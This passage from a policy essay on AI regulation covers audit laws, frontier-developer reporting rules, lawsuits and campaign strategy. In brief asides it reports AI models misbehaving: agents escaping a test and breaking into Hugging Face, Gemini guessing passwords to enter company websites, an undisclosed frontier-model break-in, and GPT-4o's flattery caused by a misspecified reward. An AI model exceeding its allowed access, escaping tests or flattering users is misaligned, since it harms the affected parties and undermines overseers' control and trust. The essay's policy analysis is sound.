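The city has not enforced the law vigorously either. In December 2025 the State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

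The law produced some public figures and some paid work for auditors, but there is no good evidence on whether it reduced discrimination. Its method would also be of little help in testing for misalignment. An impact ratio requires an agreed measure and many similar decisions, but auditors of a frontier agent are looking for rare behaviour that they may not have thought of, in a system that may recognise that it is being tested.

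### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a normal deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

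The reporting deadlines wouldn't have solved the problem in Philadelphia. SB 53 defines a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip would not count. Even if it had, a 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have required a report by 1 October, and a 15-day limit by 13 October, but neither would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. SB 53 also sets no minimum period for keeping records of what models do, so a developer that deletes its transcripts after 30 days may have nothing to report.

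These laws avoid one weakness of New York City's hiring law. They define the companies they cover largely by computing power and revenue, so a large developer can't easily decide that it is exempt. New York has also opened a register of developers, which should show regulators who has to comply. The drafters may have chosen these thresholds because of the hiring law, but they could equally have taken them from earlier frontier bills. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, already used a computing threshold and would have required yearly outside audits.

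Few staff appear to have moved from overseeing hiring software to overseeing frontier models. The city's consumer agency enforces the hiring law, while a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the RAISE Act. The best-known outside testers of frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research, started by testing for dangerous capabilities and deception and had no background in hiring software. So there is only weak evidence that bias audits prepared anyone to audit frontier systems. The audits still offer useful practical lessons, namely that auditors need a right to the data and that the regulator needs to check who has failed to report.

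Illinois will also have to ensure that audits examine more than paperwork. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass every year. Access to activity records would let auditors check what the models did.

There is already some evidence that outside review can uncover incidents. Anthropic found the January break-in when it noticed the transcripts missing from its July search while collecting material for METR. This is a single case, and Anthropic had invited the review. But it involved a misaligned action by a frontier model, so it is more relevant than any evidence from the hiring audits. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but thought it showed the need for independent verification.

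### Lawsuits as a source of documents

Plaintiffs can obtain internal documents that no disclosure law covers, because each side in an American civil case can demand relevant emails, test results and testimony from the other. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company points to its protections for young users.

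One of the first private suits came in August 2025 from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months before his death. They accuse OpenAI of rushing the safety tests of GPT-4o. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. If that is true, the company had the warning signs and did not act on them, and keeping records longer would not have helped.

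These tests can also be relevant to misalignment. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. This was a case of goal misspecification in a consumer product. OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific test for flattery before release, and that it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Documents about such decisions would show how a frontier developer weighs vague warnings against its launch schedule.

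Lawsuits have probably led companies to change their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued it. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations in November 2025 while facing several suits over harm to children. But both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press. The changes restrict who can use a chatbot or how, and they don't show that either company tested its models more thoroughly for misalignment.

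Outside researchers may see little of the evidence, because courts often let companies keep documents confidential and many cases settle before trial, as Character.AI's did in January 2026. A state attorney general can insist on publishing documents as part of a settlement, but a grieving family may not be able to afford to.

A lawsuit over misaligned agents could reveal more. ABC News reports that OpenAI is being sued over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs will presumably want the agents' logs and the records of how OpenAI set up the test, which a safety auditor would also need.

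### When companies have a reason not to look

A company that searches its records may find evidence that others can use against it. Anthropic told the police about the false tip, which led to public criticism and news stories around the world. Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and got into three real companies' websites during a test in May 2026, but Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to a report in The Verge that Bot Mutiny summarises. Google says the model stopped each time.

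Social media has a longer record. In 2025, court filings in lawsuits by American school districts described a Meta study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. The plaintiffs allege that Meta ended the research because of this result, while Meta says the method was flawed. The case supports both sides of the argument about lawsuits, because the litigation made the study public but the prospect of more suits gives companies a reason not to begin similar research.

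The law does penalise ignorance to some extent, because a court in a negligence case can consider what a company should have known as well as what it knew. But a memo showing that managers knew of a danger is much stronger evidence than an argument that they should have looked for it, and it can support punitive damages. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but no similar general protection covers a test that revealed the defect.

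Aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could similarly reduce a developer's regulatory fines for incidents it finds and reports, while leaving victims free to sue. The reduction should not apply to a developer that ignored what it found.

Such leniency would work better if developers also had a duty to search their records. Legislators could require frontier developers to keep transcripts of their own agent tests for at least a year, to search them regularly for unauthorised actions, and to let an auditor repeat the search on a sample. Transcripts of internal tests contain much less customer data than public chatbot conversations, so this would do little harm to privacy. A developer that deleted its transcripts or never searched them would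 then break the law, even if nobody could prove that an agent had done harm.

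## Whether campaigns on present harms help or hurt action on misalignment

Present-harm measures can also affect misalignment through politics. People who worry about misalignment have to decide whether to join campaigns against deepfakes or data centres, or to campaign only on misalignment. Joining could win them allies and useful laws, but it could also take up their time and damage their credibility.

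### The case for and against joining

In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, supporters of a broad coalition argued that present harms and misalignment have the same political cause. In their view, a few companies make decisions that put everyone else at risk, whether their systems are crude text predictors or close to superintelligence. They concluded that people worried about either problem should want slower research, less hype and more public scrutiny. As a precedent, they cited solar geoengineering, which they thought a much smaller coalition had delayed for a decade.

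The argument is strongest for measures that restrict AI companies in general, and weaker where the camps want different things. For example, some people worried about misalignment have preferred only a few frontier developers, because that would reduce racing. People worried about present harms often see that concentration of power as part of the problem.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a related case for working with the wider public, because everyday worries about job loss, cyberattacks and surveillance connect to the fear of losing control of AI.

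Like those who wanted to fund creators' lawsuits, supporters also hope that a law passed for one harm will later cover others. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites Britain's Online Safety Act, which followed public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a schoolgirl who had seen harmful material on Instagram. Ministers can add offences to the act, and Ofcom can extend its codes. The essay calls the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for frontier AI its least proven claim. The Grok case supports this claim a little, because Ofcom's investigation of X led to restrictions on a frontier developer's chatbot, though only on the images it made.

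Opponents think joint campaigns use up attention and goodwill. A legislator who has spent months fighting for a data centre bill may have little influence left for a treaty on superintelligence. Some opponents add that action on misalignment mostly helps with present harms, rather than the reverse. Halting the most advanced AI would also delay many present harms, but someone who thinks bias is the main problem with AI may fix the bias and let development continue.

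Two further objections are that joint campaigns tie AI safety to weak or partisan arguments, and that these campaigns are dishonest if the campaigners hide their main reason for campaigning.

### Whether concern about one risk reduces concern about another

The distraction argument is more often made against people who talk about extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged them to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* examines.

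Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk from AI lowers concern about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people (9,300 American and 1,500 British). One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI causing a catastrophe. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

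In the first and third studies, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third, participants judged how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines compared with no headlines.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
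| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two effects in the first row and the +0.18 effect stayed statistically significant after a correction for the many tests. The first-row effect was weaker when Study 3 repeated the question on a ten-point scale.

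The −0.42 effect is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, so reading these headlines probably doesn't lower the rating by much more than 0.2 points out of ten. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

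This is good evidence about what individuals think just after reading a few headlines, but weaker evidence about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the study doesn't settle the effects on political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A survey participant can worry more about both risks at once, but a parliamentary committee can't give the same day to both deepfakes and AI agents.

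The experiment also doesn't settle whether talk of present harms lowers concern about extinction, which is the effect that matters to someone deciding whether to join a campaign against deepfakes. Critics of the study's wider use have pointed out that a result in one direction need not hold in the other. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but in the article they analyse only the effects of the catastrophe headlines. They have published their data, so other researchers could check for the reverse effect without a new survey.

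A course project with 82 participants tested whether asking people about AI bias first lowers their concern about AI safety, and whether the reverse happens. It found neither effect, and participants who considered safety first were more supportive of policies against bias. But if the project split its participants evenly, it had a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was large, about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

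*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's result to argue that claims that one worry about AI distracts from another are generally false. Events in Congress fit that view. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 current members who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), up from a handful in early 2023. American legislators passed many laws on present harms over the same period. Those laws did not stop members from discussing loss of control, though the issue might have gained attention faster without them. The essay counts only about three members who would push for safety even if it somewhat hurt their own interests.

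### What moves people to act

Campaigners need people to worry, but also to sign petitions and contact their representatives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst.

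This method ranks the messages against each other, so it can't show how many people would act on the best one or whether anyone would act on the worst. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

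In both studies, extinction is a poor opening topic for a mass campaign, but the results on jobs differ. Neither study shows that someone who signs a petition because of a power station will later support rules for frontier agents.

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns on present harms could help with misalignment through the laws they produce. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for instance, could lead to laws on safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. But they accept that a campaign could stop at age limits for chatbots or a symbolic ban. New York City's bias audit law did require outside checks, but it did little to prepare anyone to audit a frontier system.

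For a campaigner, what a bill requires therefore matters more than which harm the campaign publicizes. A child-safety bill could help overseers find a misaligned agent if it requires developers to report serious faults in their models, but not if it only requires users to prove their age.

### A doubtful figure on falling concern

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, even though talk of extinction increased. If true, this would suggest that campaigns about extinction failed or even backfired.

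The essay credits the figure to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries. But the figure does not appear in *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), Seismic's announcement of the survey. Seismic did the fieldwork in June 2025, so the survey could show a two-year fall only if compared with an earlier poll. In November 2025, Trippenbach and Scala, who both work at Seismic, wrote with their co-authors that concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. They cited the same survey among their sources.

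The claimed fall therefore has no confirmed source, and Seismic's own staff contradict it. Someone may have compared two polls that asked different questions. Wording and cut-offs can change a result by this much. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 85% of Americans were concerned in August 2025, but only 58% were "very" or "extremely" concerned.

Surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities found that Americans' general worry about AI rose between 2023 and early 2025. The survey question covered every kind of harm, so the results don't show how concern about loss of control changed. But they don't support the idea that the public was losing interest in AI's dangers.

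### ControlAI's campaigns on deepfakes and extinction

ControlAI has campaigned on both kinds of risk in the UK. One of its early campaigns promoted the supply-chain proposal against deepfakes. According to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, the campaign won public support from 64 legislators in the UK's parliaments and assemblies between December 2023 and June 2024, and formed a coalition of organisations, most of which did not work on AI risk.

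A later campaign asks legislators to sign a statement about extinction and superintelligence. The statement had 112 signatures by early 2026. lgonza and a co-author (2026) report 125 signatures by 5 May, from more than 160 meetings, with about three staff working on the UK parliaments.

| Campaign and period | Legislators | Months | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, December 2023 to June 2024 | 64 | 7 | 9.1 |
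| Extinction risk, December 2024 to early 2026 | 112 | About 14 | 8.0 |
| Extinction risk, December 2024 to May 2026 | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| Extinction risk, counted from the official launch in March 2025 | 125 | 14 | 8.9 |

The rates are similar, which is surprising if politicians are unwilling to hear about extinction. But they are hard to compare, for several reasons.

The deepfake campaign asked legislators to support a ban with duties for everyone from the user to the company renting out chips. The extinction statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't specify what the regulation should contain. It also notes that experts have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and a legislator can accept that they have done so without sharing their fear. Deepfakes were already a familiar problem, while few politicians had heard of superintelligence.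 The deepfake campaign ended as Britain prepared for the July 2024 general election, and ControlAI's page doesn't list how many people worked on it.

The deepfake campaign may also have helped the extinction campaign. lgonza describes ControlAI as starting in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts, but 64 legislators had publicly supported it only six months earlier. Some of them lost or left their seats at the election, but members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures did not have to stand. Comparing the two campaigns' lists of supporters would help test this. The more names they share, the more likely it is that work on deepfakes won allies for work on extinction.

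The person who devised the extinction campaign draws a firmer conclusion, that the signatures prove many policy experts wrong. Those experts had advised ControlAI to discuss "current issues" because politicians would not listen to talk of extinction. The campaign's creator thinks persuasion is the easy part, because most legislators have never heard the argument, and that groups avoiding the subject have wasted a decade on more sophisticated plans that let them avoid an awkward conversation.

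Critics replied that a signature is weak evidence of commitment. Only about 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members, and 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots in the same period. One critic looked up five of the MPs among the signatories and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing about AI or something on deepfakes, Grok or the effect of data centres on the climate.

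lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. A campaign for a climate and nature bill, for example, won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 3.7 a month. But both belong to a group that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and ControlAI commented on their draft. One of their own comparisons is also less flattering. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law collected 412 MPs' signatures on a motion in three and a half years, or 9.8 a month, and Parliament passed the law.

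The strongest evidence for the extinction campaign is an amendment that one of its supporters proposed in March 2026 and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. This would increase control over frontier systems, whereas a deepfake ban would control only one kind of output. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by May.

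### Whether campaigners must give their main reason

A critic within the AI safety community objected more harshly to ControlAI's deepfake campaign, calling it misleading and accusing it of choosing extreme statistics to exaggerate the problem. The critic guessed that the campaign's real purpose was to slow AI down, and thought the downsides of substantial AI regulation to stop deepfakes would far outweigh the benefits if there were no risk of extinction. Another critic was glad that ControlAI had moved on, saying that campaigns on current issues often lead people to exaggerate.

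The extinction campaign's originator denied that the deepfake campaign had misled anyone. Deepfakes make fraud easier, and most people abhor sexual images made without consent, whatever they think of superintelligence. The originator asked for the cost–benefit argument, which the critic had not given. But the originator had also written that ControlAI began with short campaigns "to get things going funding-wise", so concern about deepfakes was not the only motive.

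A campaigner's claim about deepfakes can be true even if the campaigner has other motives for making it. In what Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement, people support the same policy for different reasons. Such an agreement can be honest if the partners know each other's reasons. It becomes deceptive if one partner hides a reason and either would drop the policy without it or exaggerates the public reason to compensate.

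The two sides of this dispute agree more than their tone suggests. The originator also thinks that people who believe in extinction risk and work on AI policy should say so plainly. *The current AI strategic landscape* says that campaigners should work on what they believe in, and that conservatives should not have to pretend to be leftists, or leftists to be conservatives.

Before joining a campaign on present harms, people worried about misalignment can ask whether they would support the measure even if misalignment were not a danger. If they would, they can argue for a deepfake ban, for example, on its merits and mention misalignment when asked. It is better for those who support a measure only because of misalignment to say so, because allies who discover this later may not cooperate again, though nobody seems to have measured how often that happens. Sanders's data centre bill largely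 avoids the problem because its opening findings mention extinction.

### The predicted backlash against the data centre moratorium

When Sanders announced the bill in March 2026, some supporters of a treaty banning superintelligence opposed it. They expected even a year-long freeze to delay frontier AI by only months, which agrees with the calculations for S. 4214, but they were more worried about the politics than about the short delay.

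They thought the public would see a ban on data centres as an environmental measure, whatever Sanders intended. They considered the complaints about water and energy weak, and feared that AI safety would become associated with those complaints and with the populist left. Opponents could then dismiss every later proposal to regulate computing power as environmentalism in disguise. The best outcome they could imagine was that the bill would fail but make a pause on AI a respectable idea.

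Events since then have been closer to that best outcome than to the backlash. The bill has not passed. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another bill, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It addresses the danger directly, as the critics had wanted, though they wanted a treaty rather than a national bill. Krueger recalls that many people dismissed it as a messaging exercise. After the November elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Democrats to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of their agenda.

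The data centre bill may have had little to do with legislators' move towards a ban on superintelligence. OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July, and Amodei called for slower progress in September. Either event could have prompted that move even if Sanders had never mentioned data centres.

The evidence on whether the issue has become partisan is also mixed. The House members who urged Congress to pass the moratorium in November were all Democrats, and *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a split between left and right as almost inevitable. But New Hampshire's Republican governor, Kelly Ayotte, adopted the call for a moratorium and won re-election. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans still trust businesses' use of AI more than other groups do, but their trust fell more than any other group's over a year, from 41% to 35%. If Republicans were rallying to the industry's defence,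 their trust should have risen.

Opponents of regulation also have less reason to organise against a bill that hasn't passed than against a law that stops construction. The predicted backlash could still come if Congress adopts a moratorium.

### Rival readings of the midterms

In November, voters opposed the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after a campaign focused on a moratorium. Many commentators saw the results as a revolt against higher power bills and unwanted buildings.

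Krueger, an AI researcher, thinks voters want a pause on AI development itself, and cites polls in which Americans of both parties support one. Krueger also advocates a pause, and founded Evitable, a non-profit that warns the public about AI's risks. This advocacy is a reason to look at what voters actually decided, though it doesn't make the polls wrong.

Votes on data centre measures don't show how many people worry about misalignment, because a voter who fears superintelligence and one who dislikes the noise of cooling fans mark the same box. Such measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so 40 wins out of 41 may overstate how strongly people feel across the country. The polls Krueger cites measure support for a pause more directly, but respondents who support one may not rank it above wages or healthcare.

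The Texas result is just as hard to interpret, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins that day. Hinojosa might have won without mentioning data centres. Ayotte's victory is slightly better evidence that a moratorium appeals to voters, since she won as a Republican in a good year for Democrats, but it is only one race.

Transformer's election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It also found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top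 the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Those hearings could help with misalignment even if most voters were thinking about their electricity bills. A committee that summons a company's executives to discuss power use can also ask about escaped agents and demand the records. But if members of Congress conclude that voters only wanted lower bills, they can make operators pay for grid upgrades, which would barely affect frontier development.
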